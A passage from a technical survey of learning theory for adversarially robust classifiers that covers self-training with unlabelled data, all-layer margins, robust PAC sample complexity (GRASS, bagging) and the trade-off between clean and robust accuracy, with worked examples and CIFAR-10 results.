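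For Gaussian noise, the constant is at most 0.16%, so the teacher may mislabel no more than about one input in 600. No classifier can be that accurate unless the class means are at least 5.9 standard deviations apart. The requirement probably reflects the proof more than the method. The expected turn is towards μ for any teacher better than chance, but the proof bounds the harm from wrong pseudo-labels separately and more crudely. To train a good enough teacher, the method needs a number of labels proportional to d and classes that are far enough apart. In Carmon and colleagues' example, 10 labels were enough because the signal grew with d.

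The theorem concerns standard error, but it extends to robust error if B(x) is a Euclidean ball of radius r. An attack then lowers the score of the true class by r for every θ of length 1, so μ remains the best direction and the same calculation bounds the excess robust error. Dan and colleagues showed that the best robust direction usually differs from μ under ℓ∞ attacks. More unlabelled data would not correct this difference.

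### The all-layer margin

Wei and colleagues' population guarantee carries over to a finite sample only if a network that is consistent around its training inputs is also consistent around new ones. The score margin is poorly suited to proving this for deep networks, because later layers can amplify a small change in an early one. If ten layers each double their input, such a change grows about a thousandfold, and bounds based on the score margin can grow with it.

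Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, introduced the all-layer margin to avoid this problem. For a network with p layers, add a disturbance eᵢ to the output of each layer i, scaled by the size of that layer's input. The all-layer margin for an input x and a label y is the smallest value of

√(‖e₁‖² + … + ‖eₚ‖²)

that makes the network predict something other than y. It is zero if the network already does so. For a linear classifier and inputs of length 1, it is the same as the score margin.

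For example, a network might multiply its input by 2 and then by 3, and predict the class from the sign of the result. For the input 1, the score is 6. The smallest disturbance that brings the score to zero is −2 in the first layer, so the all-layer margin is 2. If the second layer multiplies by 300 instead, the score rises to 600 but the all-layer margin is still 2.

The robust version, m_B(x), is the smallest all-layer margin for the label f(x) at any x′ in B(x). It is zero if f is inconsistent at x, and it does not involve the true label. Wei and colleagues use it to bound inconsistency over the whole distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ over n random unlabelled inputs, every network with the given arrangement of layers satisfies, for every h > 0,

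inc(f) ≤ S(h) + Õ( √q · Σ‖Wᵢ‖ / (h√n) ) + ζ.

- S(h) is the share of the n inputs for which m_B(x) is at most h.
- The middle term accounts for the flexibility of the network. Here q is the width of the widest hidden layer, and ‖Wᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer i. The symbol Õ hides a constant and logarithmic factors.
- ζ accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. It is of order √((log(1/δ) + p log n)/n).

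A larger h reduces the middle term but increases S(h). Since the bound holds for all h at once, one can choose the best h after training.

The proof relies on two networks with close weights having close all-layer margins on every input. A finite list of reference networks can therefore represent all the others, and its length depends on the sum of the layers' norms instead of their product.

A similar bound holds for the student's disagreement with the teacher. Let D(h) be the share of unlabelled inputs whose all-layer margin for the pseudo-label is at most h. Substituting both bounds into the objective J gives

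err(f) ≤ (c+1)/(c−1) · D(h) + 2c/(c−1) · S(h) − err(t) + sampling terms,

where the sampling terms are of the same kind as the last two terms above. Since J also bounds robust error, so does this expression. With c = 6, a teacher error of 10%, D(h) = 10% and S(h) = 0.1%, it gives the familiar 4.24% before the sampling terms. If D(h) and S(h) are each one percentage point higher, it gives 8.04%.

### How large the finite-sample bound is

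The hidden constant rules out an exact calculation. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, list Wei and Ma's result among the bounds that nobody can compute for this reason. But the definition of the all-layer margin gives a rough idea of how large the middle term must be. Take a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. A disturbance no larger than ‖Wᵢ‖ can cancel the entire output of layer i, and with it all information about the input. The all-layer margin therefore cannot exceed the smallest ‖Wᵢ‖. If h is at least that large, S(h) is 100% and the bound is useless. If h is smaller, Σ‖Wᵢ‖/h is at least p, so the middle term is at least

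p√(q/n),

apart from the hidden factors. For 10 layers, a width of 1,000 and half a million unlabelled inputs, this is 45%. Reducing it to 1% would take a billion inputs.

Still, halving this term takes only four times as many inputs, while the corresponding factor for Rigollet's density estimate grows exponentially with the number of features.

Other bounds based on the size of a network's weights are much looser. Bazinet and colleagues evaluated one that gave upper limits on test error of about 3 × 10⁸% for an MNIST network and 4 × 10²¹% for a CIFAR-10 network, when the actual test errors were 0.5% and 5.8%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also concludes that most bounds of this type are vacuous, meaning they guarantee nothing. *Position* (2025) recommends treating such quantities as diagnostics for comparing networks, not as practical certificates.

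Experiments suggest that the all-layer margin is useful in this way. Wei and Ma trained networks to have larger all-layer margins by perturbing every hidden layer during training in the direction that raises the loss. On CIFAR-10, this reduced one network's error on unperturbed images from 3.8% to 3.0%. Combined with adversarial training, it reduced robust error for the same type of network from 45.5% to 42.4% at a perturbation size of 8/255. Wei and colleagues added the technique to the consistency penalty in self-training and improved accuracy on all six tasks, by 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points. Each result comes from a single training run, and in the six self-training tasks the teacher had learned from a different source of images.

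A learner who only wants to assess one trained student can set aside some unlabelled inputs before training and measure disagreement and inconsistency on them, without needing a bound that covers every network. Bazinet and colleagues use this idea to bound standard error. A network's error is at most the error of a simpler substitute plus the rate at which the two disagree, and one can estimate that rate from unlabelled inputs. For a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 5.8%, their best upper bound was 17.4%.

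Like (A), such a bound would never fall below the teacher's error if the teacher were the substitute. J can fall below that error because it uses expansion. If c = 6 and the teacher's error is known, 10,000 fresh inputs determine J to within about 5 percentage points, and a million to within about 0.5. But computing an upper limit on J requires certificates of the student's consistency, and the value of c is still an assumption.

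### What can be measured without labels

If classes are more than 2r apart, a classifier with no robust errors exists, but we cannot establish this separation from unlabelled data. Two nearby inputs with different pseudo-labels may belong to different classes, or the teacher may have mislabelled one of them.

The teacher's score margin is easy to compute for every unlabelled input. Selecting inputs with high margins gives more accurate pseudo-labels if the teacher's mistakes are concentrated at low margins, which a learner can check only with labels. A high margin does not by itself ensure robustness, because a network's scores can change sharply within B(x). It ensures robustness in Yang and colleagues' construction only because no score can change by more than 1 within B(x).

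If there are enough training inputs and most have a large robust all-layer margin, consistency carries over to new inputs. This margin depends only on the network and the inputs, so measuring it requires no labels, but Wei and Ma expect it to be difficult to calculate exactly. For networks with smooth activations, they derive a lower bound on the all-layer margin from the score margin and the sensitivity of each layer. Extending this to the robust version would require minimising the bound over B(x), which is as hard as finding the strongest attack.

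## What can be guaranteed for every data distribution?

The theorems so far assume something about the data, for example that each class has a Gaussian distribution or that small sets within it expand. Distribution-free theory instead fixes a family of classifiers in advance and compares the learner with the best one in that family, whatever the distribution. By this standard, unlabelled data barely help in ordinary learning. In robust learning they can replace most of the labels, although the reduction in labels that researchers reported in 2022 has since shrunk.

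### Ordinary learning

The usual framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner is given a family H of two-class classifiers but no information about the distribution. In the realizable case, where some classifier in H makes no errors, the learner must reach an error of at most τ with probability at least 1 − δ. In the agnostic case, its error must be within τ of the lowest error in H, with the same probability. A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper learner may output any classifier, such as a majority vote among several members.

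The number of labels this takes depends on the VC dimension of H, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. H shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some classifier in H gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that H shatters. Consider thresholds on a line, which answer "positive" up to some point and "negative" beyond it. They shatter any single input but no pair, because they cannot make the left input negative and the right one positive, so their VC dimension is 1. For linear classifiers with d features it is d + 1. In the worst case, a learner needs order VC/τ labels in the realizable case and order VC/τ² in the agnostic case, and these numbers are also enough. ("Order" leaves out constant factors and a term for δ.)

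Knowing the distribution of the inputs improves the worst case by at most a constant factor. The hardest distributions are supported on a shattered set, and knowing where those inputs lie doesn't reveal their labels. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál asked whether such knowledge helps more on easier distributions. They assumed the learner knew the input distribution exactly, as if it had unlimited unlabelled data.

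For thresholds, a learner that doesn't know the data distribution can put its threshold at the rightmost positive example, which takes at most ln(1/δ)/τ labels. A learner that knows the distribution can put its threshold at the point that halves the probability between the rightmost positive and the leftmost negative example, which takes at most ln(2/δ)/(2τ) labels. For τ = 1% and δ = 5%, these bounds are 300 and 185 labels. Ben-David and colleagues prove that no learner can do much better on any continuous distribution, so unlabelled data save at most about half the labels. They conjectured that the saving is at most a constant factor for every family. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, showed that it can be arbitrarily large for families of infinite VC dimension.

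### Two dimensions for robust learning

A robust learner has to be right throughout B(x). Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, introduced two counterparts of the VC dimension for this task. (The U in their names is the papers' symbol for the perturbation set.)

- VC_U is the largest number of inputs such that, for every way of labelling them, some classifier in H gives each input its label throughout its perturbation set.
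- RS_U, the robust shattering dimension, is the largest number of contested points that H can decide independently. A contested point belongs to the perturbation sets of two inputs, a and b. Deciding it means labelling either all of B(a) positive or all of B(b) negative, and H must contain a classifier for every combination of decisions.

VC_U is at most RS_U, since a and b may be the same input. RS_U is at most the ordinary VC dimension, because the contested points receive every combination of labels.

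Montasser and colleagues prove that, in the realizable case, a robust learner with only labelled examples needs at least order RS_U/τ of them. Attias and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled data, order VC_U/τ labels suffice, up to logarithmic factors.

RS_U can exceed VC_U by any amount. Take n groups of three points on a line, a, m and b, with a distance r between neighbours and large gaps between groups. An attacker with radius r can turn a into m, b into m, and m into either a or b. Every classifier in H labels each a positive and each b negative, but H contains all 2ⁿ ways of labelling the midpoints m. A classifier in H can label all of B(a) positive but never all of it negative, and the reverse holds for B(b). B(m) always contains both labels. No input can therefore be given both labels robustly by classifiers in H, so VC_U = 0. But for every way of picking either a or b in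 each group, H contains a classifier that labels all the picked points robustly, so RS_U = n.

If some classifier in H has zero robust error, the data contain only one of a and b from each group, because a requires a positive midpoint and b a negative one. The learner has to find out which one occurs, and an unlabelled example shows this as well as a labelled one. With 1,000 equally common groups, a learner that guesses the midpoints of unseen groups needs about 3,900 inputs for an expected robust error of 1%. Supervised learning uses a label for each of these inputs, but a learner with unlabelled data needs none.

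The same idea works for any family. A learner that knew all possible inputs could discard every classifier that is inconsistent at any of them, and the classifier with zero robust error would remain. The remaining classifiers shatter at most VC_U of the possible inputs. By (B), their robust error equals their standard error, because their inconsistency is zero. Ordinary learning can then find a robust classifier from order VC_U/τ labels, and in the worst case no learner can do so with fewer.

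### The GRASS algorithm

In practice, the learner sees only a sample of the possible inputs. Attias and colleagues handle this with GRASS, the generic adversarially robust semi-supervised learner.

1. Replace each classifier in H by a partial version that gives no answer wherever the original is inconsistent. A missing answer counts as an error.
2. Use the labelled examples and the partial classifiers to learn a teacher with a standard error of at most τ/3.
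3. Let the teacher label the unlabelled inputs, with an arbitrary label wherever it gives no answer.
4. Train a student on the pseudo-labelled inputs with a supervised robust learner. Its robust error against the pseudo-labels must come within τ/3 of the lowest in H.

This is robust self-training, except that the student does not reuse the labelled examples and the teacher does not come from ordinary training. Using partial classifiers reduces the number of labels needed. The standard error of a partial classifier equals the robust error of the original, and the VC dimension of the partial family is VC_U, so the teacher needs only order VC_U/τ labels, up to logarithmic factors, even if the VC dimension of H is infinite. Fitting the labelled examples is not enough, because a classifier can be correct and consistent around all of them and inconsistent everywhere else. Attias and colleagues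 use a more elaborate learner for this step, which takes a majority vote among many predictors.

The student's robust error is then at most τ. In the earlier bound rob(f) ≤ rob(f*) + 2 err(t), the best classifier f* has zero robust error and the teacher's error contributes 2τ/3. The student's finite sample adds another τ/3 to the bound.

The supervised learner in step 4 determines how many unlabelled inputs GRASS needs. If that number is finite, the labelled and unlabelled examples must still total at least order RS_U/τ, so unlabelled data replace labels without reducing the total number of examples needed.

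### When no classifier in the family is perfect

In the agnostic case, let η be the lowest robust error in H. The teacher's standard error is at most η + τ/3, so the same sum bounds the robust error by η + 2(η + τ/3) + τ/3 = 3η + τ. The number of labelled examples needed is of order VC_U/τ².

With η = 5% and τ = 3%, the bound is 18%. Once η reaches a third, the bound guarantees nothing. This is a serious limitation for photographs, since the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks described earlier have robust errors of 42% to 53%. A richer family might contain a much better classifier, but its dimensions would usually be larger too.

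Attias and colleagues prove that reaching η + τ requires on the order of RS_U/τ² labels, even if the learner knows the input distribution completely. The groups of three points show why, because without realizability the learner can no longer infer an input's label from the input alone. Suppose that a accounts for 70% of the inputs in each group and b for 30%. The true label of b is always negative, but the true label of a is positive in only five sevenths of the groups, chosen at random.

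The best classifier in H makes the midpoint positive in those groups and negative in the others. It is robustly right on a in five sevenths of the groups and on b in the rest, so its robust error is 41.4%. If a learner has no label from a group and answers "positive" throughout it, the learner is right on 5/7 of 70%, or 50%, on average. Answering "negative" throughout also gives 50%, and no other choice is better. To approach 41.4%, the learner needs labels from a large share of the n groups, although VC_U is still 0. Attias and colleagues leave open the lowest multiple of η that a learner can reach with order VC_U labels.

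### Why proper learners fail

Idealised adversarial training selects the classifier in H with the fewest robust errors on the training data. It is therefore a proper learner, and Montasser and colleagues show that proper learners can fail even when H has a VC dimension of 1.

The construction uses 3k inputs with separate perturbation sets, all of them truly positive. Each classifier in H outputs "negative" only at k weak spots, which lie in the perturbation sets of k different inputs, and no two classifiers share a weak spot. The data distribution contains only the 2k inputs around which one particular classifier has no weak spots. After k examples, a proper learner can choose a classifier with no weak spots around the inputs it has seen, but the k weak spots must then lie around the other inputs, at least half of which are in the distribution. On average, at least k/2 of the 2k possible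 inputs are therefore open to attack, so the expected robust error is at least 25%.

Montasser and colleagues combine such constructions for every k into one family, still of VC dimension 1, that no proper learner can learn, however many examples it gets. Attias and colleagues note that unlabelled data don't help, because every label in the construction is already positive. A proper learner succeeds only if it knows the input distribution itself.

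An improper learner can simply output the majority vote of any three classifiers in H. This vote is right everywhere, because at most one of the three is wrong at any given point.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) shows that a learner with some tolerance need not move far outside H. The attacker can move inputs by r, but the learner is compared with the best classifier at the larger radius (1 + γ)r. The learner selects a classifier with the fewest robust errors at the larger radius, then labels each point by that classifier's majority vote over the ball of radius γr around it. The vote removes isolated errors. If it is wrong at a point within r of x, the original classifier must be wrong on at least half of the ball around that point, and the whole ball lies within (1 + γ)r of x. Errors covering that much of a ball are much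 easier to detect from a sample. The voting is still necessary because proper learners can fail even with tolerance.

Ashtiani and colleagues also use unlabelled data, but without a teacher. For each way of labelling the unlabelled inputs that some classifier in H fits robustly, they keep one such classifier. They then use the labelled examples only to select from this finite list. In the realizable case, the number of labels needed for a fixed target error grows with VC_U at the larger radius and with the logarithm of the number of unlabelled inputs. The method is hard to run, because even 100 unlabelled inputs have about 10³⁰ possible labellings.

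### Bagging and the cost of robustness

The best supervised robust learner known in 2022 that worked without tolerance needed on the order of VC·VC*/τ examples, up to logarithmic factors. VC* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in H that can produce every combination of labels as the input varies. VC* is always below 2^(VC+1) but can come very close, and for a VC dimension of 10 it can be as high as 2,047.

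Two papers removed this factor in 2026. In August, Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* proved that order VC/τ examples are enough in the realizable case. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* independently proved the same result and added an optimal bound for the agnostic case. Both use bagging, a classical technique that trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and takes a majority vote.

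Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, binomial bagging, considers every subset of the training examples. For each subset it finds a classifier in H with the fewest robust errors, and all these classifiers then vote. (A random subset retains each example with probability 1/2, hence "binomial".)

The proof for the realizable case leaves out one example at a time and tests on it the vote of classifiers trained on subsets of the others. If the vote makes a robust error on q of the n examples, each of those q examples has a perturbed input zᵢ in B(xᵢ) that the vote mislabels. At least half of the classifiers trained without example i therefore mislabel zᵢ, while those trained with it label zᵢ correctly because they fit their own examples robustly. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier mislabels at least q/4 of the points zᵢ, so at least 1/16 of the subsets produce a classifier that mislabels at least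 q/5 of them.

However, a family of VC dimension v can produce at most (eq/v)^v patterns of errors on q points, if q is at least v. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 1/(16(eq/v)^v) of all subsets. These subsets all lack the same q/5 examples, and only a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do. Hence

2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/v)^v,

which is impossible once q reaches 60v. The expected robust error is therefore at most about 60v/n. For a VC dimension of 10, 60,000 examples bring it down to 1%.

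The size of the perturbation sets does not matter in this argument, because the attacker has to find a single point that the majority misclassifies. Against a proper learner, the attacker can use a different misclassified point for each classifier the learner might have chosen.

Training on all 2ⁿ subsets is impossible in practice, but a number of random subsets of order VC* is enough, apart from logarithmic terms. Montasser proves that this cannot be improved in general, because for some families a learner that trains fewer than VC* classifiers in this way has a robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. The dual VC dimension therefore still affects how much computation is needed, but no longer how much data.

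### What remains of the label saving

The new bounds also reduce the number of unlabelled inputs that GRASS needs. Its student learns from pseudo-labels, some of which are wrong, so even the best classifier in H may have a robust error of τ/3 against them. For n examples and a lowest robust error of η, Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

rob(f) ≤ η + C( √(ηD/n) + D/n ), where D = VC + log(1/δ)

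and C is a constant. Now set η = τ/3 and n = KD/τ. The student's excess error is then at most C(1/√(3K) + 1/K)τ, which is below τ/3 if K is a large enough constant. GRASS therefore needs only order VC/τ unlabelled inputs. Montasser's agnostic bound does not shrink with η in this way, so it would give order VC/τ², up to logarithmic factors. For τ = 1%, that is 100 times as many.

The table shows what is sufficient in the realizable case, without logarithmic factors.

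| Examples | Best bound in 2022 | Best bound in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for a supervised robust learner | VC·VC*/τ | VC/τ |
| Labels for GRASS | VC_U/τ | VC_U/τ |
| Unlabelled inputs for GRASS | VC·VC*/τ | VC/τ |

In 2022, Attias and colleagues noted that GRASS with an ordinary teacher needs order VC/τ labels, which was still exponentially fewer than the known supervised bounds required. GRASS had this advantage only because those bounds were loose. A supervised robust learner is now known to need no more labels than an ordinary teacher, up to a constant factor, and no unlabelled data.

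The remaining saving in labels is the difference between RS_U and VC_U, because every supervised learner needs at least order RS_U/τ labels in the worst case. Its size depends on the family H and on the attacker. If B(x) contains only x, all three dimensions are equal and there is no saving. There is also little saving if the attacker can turn any input into any other, because only constant classifiers are then robust and a supervised learner needs just one example in the realizable case, even if H contains every possible classifier.

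Linear classifiers show that the surviving part can be large for a natural family. Let the inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin in d dimensions, let B(x) be a Euclidean ball of radius r, and let H contain the linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. The VC dimension of H is d, but VC_U is only about 1/r² if d is at least that large, as Attias and colleagues note. The reason is that if H robustly shatters x₁, …, xₖ, then for every choice of signs yᵢ = ±1 some vector w of length 1 satisfies yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ r for all i. Adding these inequalities gives

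‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖ ≥ kr.

For random signs, however, the squared length of this sum averages Σ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most k. So k²r² ≤ k, which gives k ≤ 1/r². For r = 0.1, k is at most 100, regardless of the number of features.

RS_U grows with the number of features, d. Take the flat boundary through the origin perpendicular to a unit vector u. Along each of d − 1 mutually perpendicular directions within this boundary, mark a point p close to the origin, and let a = p + ru and b = p − ru. The balls of radius r around a and b touch the boundary at p from opposite sides. Tilting the boundary slightly can move it to either side of each marked point independently. If the tilt is small enough, the whole ball around the input chosen from each pair, a or b, stays on the correct side. RS_U is therefore at least d − 1.

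With a million features and r = 0.1, a supervised robust learner needs at least order 1,000,000/τ labels in the worst case. GRASS needs order 100/τ labels, up to logarithmic factors, and order 1,000,000/τ unlabelled inputs. Few labels are enough to train a teacher that is usually right on clean inputs, but finding the exact tilt takes many unlabelled inputs.

Robust self-training usually uses a teacher from ordinary training, which does not exploit consistency. The worst-case guarantee for self-training then requires on the order of VC/τ labels, so distribution-free theory gives it no advantage over supervised robust learning, and any reduction in labels must come from properties of the data distribution.

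### Why the Gaussian gap is no contradiction

According to the 2026 bounds, robustness requires at most a constant factor more examples than standard accuracy in the worst case. Yet in the Gaussian example with ten billion features, 10 labels were enough for reasonable standard accuracy, while 107 were too few for robustness.

The two results concern different ranges of sample size. Linear classifiers with ten billion features have a VC dimension of about ten billion, so a bound of order VC/τ requires about 10¹³ examples for an error of one in a thousand, in both ordinary and robust learning. On Gaussian data, the averaging rule needed only 79,000 labels to be robust. The Gaussian model is thus much easier than the worst case for both kinds of learning, but the gap between them arises because it is easier still for ordinary learning. This gap appears when there are far fewer examples than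 features, where the distribution-free bounds guarantee nothing. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues grows only as √d/log d, so it doesn't conflict with an upper bound that grows as d.

Neural networks for images usually have millions of weights, and their VC dimension is typically at least as large. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 labelled images, and even with ten times as many unlabelled ones, n is smaller than VC/τ for any useful τ. Experiments on such data therefore fall in the same range as the Gaussian example, where the value of unlabelled data depends on the distribution.

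## Does robust self-training cost accuracy on clean inputs?

The guarantees so far mainly bound robust error. But most inputs a classifier receives in use are unperturbed, and adversarial training usually lowers its accuracy on these. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found that the robust networks were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on clean inputs, depending on the benchmark.

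### Why the trade-off is puzzling

Accuracy and robustness can be incompatible. In Zhang and colleagues' example with alternating segments, the attacker could push every input into the other class, so no classifier did well on both. But people barely notice the changes made in attacks on photographs, so a classifier that labelled photographs as people do would be both accurate and robust.

Adversarially trained networks withstand attack on nearly all their CIFAR-10 training images, so the problem lies in generalisation, not in a family of classifiers too limited to contain one that is both accurate and robust. This is odd because adversarial training gives the learner extra information that is correct, namely that the label stays the same throughout B(x).

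*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2019) reports that, for networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy shrank as the number of labelled images grew, which suggests that a shortage of data causes it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) explains how this can happen and proves that robust self-training prevents the loss in a linear model.

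### How correct labels can raise the error

Their model is linear regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class. The target is y = θ*·x with no noise, and perturbations within B(x) never change the target. Standard error is now the average of (θ·x − y)² over clean inputs, and robust error replaces each input's squared error with the largest one in B(x) before averaging. There are fewer labelled examples than features, so many weight vectors fit the labels perfectly. Ordinary training selects the one with the smallest norm.

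In one numerical version of Raghunathan and colleagues' three-feature example, the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances 1, 9 and 1, and the true weights are (2, 0, 2). The attacker may add t·(1, 1, −1) to an input for any t between −1 and 1, which leaves the target unchanged because t·(2 + 0 − 2) = 0. The only labelled input is (0, 0, 1), with target 2.

Ordinary training gives the weights (0, 0, 2). The first weight is wrong by 2, so the standard error is 2² × 1 = 4.

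Adversarial training also requires the model to predict 2 at the perturbed input (1, 1, 0), so the first two weights must add up to 2. The shortest solution splits this sum equally, which gives (1, 1, 2). The error in the first weight falls to 1, but the second weight, which was correct, is now also wrong by 1. Because the second feature has nine times the variance of the first, the standard error rises to 1 + 9 = 10.

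The cause is that the labelled data leave some directions free, and the minimum-norm rule fills them in without regard to how much the inputs vary along each. To describe this in general, split the missing weights, θ* minus the ordinary solution, into a part v that the perturbed examples supply and a perpendicular part w that is still missing. If Σ is the matrix of average products of features, adversarial training lowers the standard error by

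vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

The error rises if the result is negative. The first term is never negative, but the second is negative if the errors from v and w partly cancelled each other, because supplying v alone ends the cancellation. In the example, v = (1, 1, 0) and w = (1, −1, 0), so the sum is 10 − 16 = −6.

Adversarial training does no harm if the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, because the second term is then zero. It also does no harm if the labelled and perturbed examples together determine every weight, because w is then zero. The trade-off therefore disappears in this model when there are enough labels.

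The same effect occurs when the predictors are smooth curves and the true function is a staircase. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, where the staircase coincides with a straight line, and ordinary training finds this line from a few examples. Adversarial training must also fit the flat step around each training input, so its curve stays flat beyond the largest of these inputs and misses every higher step. If the true function is flat everywhere, however, adversarial training lowers the error on clean inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues observed the same reduction on MNIST.

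### Why the student is no worse than its teacher

In the linear version of robust self-training, the teacher is any weight vector that fits the labels. The student must also fit the labels, and its predictions must be constant within B(x) for every labelled and unlabelled input. Among weight vectors that meet these conditions, training selects the one whose predictions have the smallest mean squared difference from the teacher's over unlimited unlabelled inputs.

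In the example, the student's third weight must be 2 and its first two must add up to 2. If the teacher is the ordinary solution (0, 0, 2), the student minimises θ₁² + 9θ₂², which gives (1.8, 0.2, 2). It puts most of the missing weight on the first feature because that feature varies less, so a mistake in its weight adds less to the error.

| Training | Weights | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
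| Ordinary | (0, 0, 2) | 4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial | (1, 1, 2) | 10 | 10 |
| Robust self-training | (1.8, 0.2, 2) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the student's standard error never exceeds the teacher's. They also prove that the student's robust error equals its standard error, because both the prediction and the target are constant within B(x).

The first follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The conditions on the student are linear equations, so the weight vectors that satisfy them form a flat set, and θ* belongs to it. Let the squared distance between two weight vectors be the mean squared difference between their predictions. The student is then the point of the flat set nearest to the teacher, so the line from teacher to student is perpendicular to the set. Writing L for standard error, t for the teacher and f for the student, we get

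L(t) = E( t(x) − f(x) )² + L(f).

The student therefore improves on its teacher by exactly their mean squared disagreement. In the example, 4 = 3.6 + 0.4. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) uses the same argument in a setting without an attacker to explain how a strong model can outperform the weaker model that labels its data.

### Noise and finite data

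The proof works only if θ* satisfies the conditions imposed on the student, and noisy labels can prevent this. Suppose noise changes the one label in the example from 2 to 5. Measured against the true targets, the teacher (0, 0, 5) has a standard error of 13, and the student (4.5, 0.5, 5) has a standard error of 17.5.

The remedy is to require only that the student be consistent, not that it fit the labels. The flat set then contains θ* again, and Pythagoras' theorem applies to any teacher, including one that learned from noisy labels. In the example, the student's error falls to 1.2. But some of the teacher's error can remain. For p features, noise variance σ² and n labels, *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020) gives a lower bound on the error with a term of order pσ²/n, which unlabelled inputs do not reduce.

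The assumption of unlimited unlabelled data matters less in the example. The student uses these inputs only to estimate how much the features vary. If it estimates the second feature's variance as q times the first's, when the true ratio is 9, its standard error is 40/(1 + q)². This is below the teacher's error of 4 if q is above 2.2, so a few dozen unlabelled inputs are almost always enough. With q = 1, the student is the same as the adversarially trained solution.

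Larger models need more data. Charikar and colleagues prove that, without an attacker, learning from n pseudo-labelled inputs adds an error that shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving this error takes 16 times as many inputs. If the student's model family can only approximate the true function, with mean squared error e, the bound grows by another term of order √e.

### From regression to classification

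The theorem does not hold for classification error. For example, 100 inputs with true label 1 might be linked by chains of neighbours, so that a consistent student must give them all the same output. If the teacher outputs 1 for 40 of them and 0 for the other 60, a student trained under squared loss outputs the average, 0.4, for every input. Its mean squared error is 0.36, compared with 0.6 for the teacher, as the theorem guarantees. But 0.4 rounds to 0, so the student misclassifies all 100 inputs, while the teacher misclassifies 60.

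If such groups make up 5% of the data and the teacher is perfect elsewhere, the student's classification error is 5% and the teacher's is 3%. Robust self-training lowers clean accuracy here even though the perturbations never change a label, there is no noise, and the student has unlimited unlabelled data.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the projection argument to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The family of classifiers must contain the true class probabilities and be convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. The student minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its own output to the teacher's, the reverse of the usual order. The paper does not consider an attacker, but its result also applies to a student that must be consistent, because averages of consistent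 classifiers are consistent. The result bounds cross-entropy, not the number of errors, which can rise while cross-entropy falls, as in the group of 100.

Neural networks with a fixed number of weights do not generally form a convex family. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) adds that it is unclear why fine-tuning should bring the student close to the projection.

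A guarantee on classification error requires an assumption about where the teacher's mistakes lie, such as expansion. Under the conditions of Wei and colleagues' theorem, with c above 3 and ν = 0, even the student's robust error is below the teacher's standard error. The group of 100 violates these conditions because its 60 mislabelled inputs have 100 neighbours within the group, which gives an expansion factor of only 1.67.

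### Results on CIFAR-10

Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with the 500,000 unlabelled images that Carmon and colleagues had collected. All networks in the table have the same architecture, and the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
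| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues' robust loss | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Consistency penalty without pseudo-labels | Yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, Zhang and colleagues' loss | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points, and robust self-training recovered 4.5 of them while also improving robustness. The consistency penalty alone recovered none of the lost accuracy, although it used the same unlabelled images. This fits the theory, in which the student stays accurate because its predictions stay close to the teacher's.

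Even so, the student was 3.4 points less accurate than a model given ordinary training, whereas the linear theorem would rule out any loss. It was 4.6 points less accurate than a model given ordinary self-training on the same images.

The loss of clean accuracy disappeared for weaker attacks. With a smaller network and changes of at most 2 steps, clean accuracy was 94.6% for ordinary training, 92.7% for adversarial training and 95.2% for robust self-training. Robust self-training also raised accuracy under attack from 77.9% to 83.5%, and at this radius it helped most when labels were scarce. But the student trained on half a million more images than the ordinary network, so the extra data may hide the fact that robustness still lowers clean accuracy.

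In a further test with rotated and shifted images, adversarial training alone raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled data would completely remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes robust self-training more modestly, as a way to achieve better combinations of the two.

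### When perturbations change the best prediction

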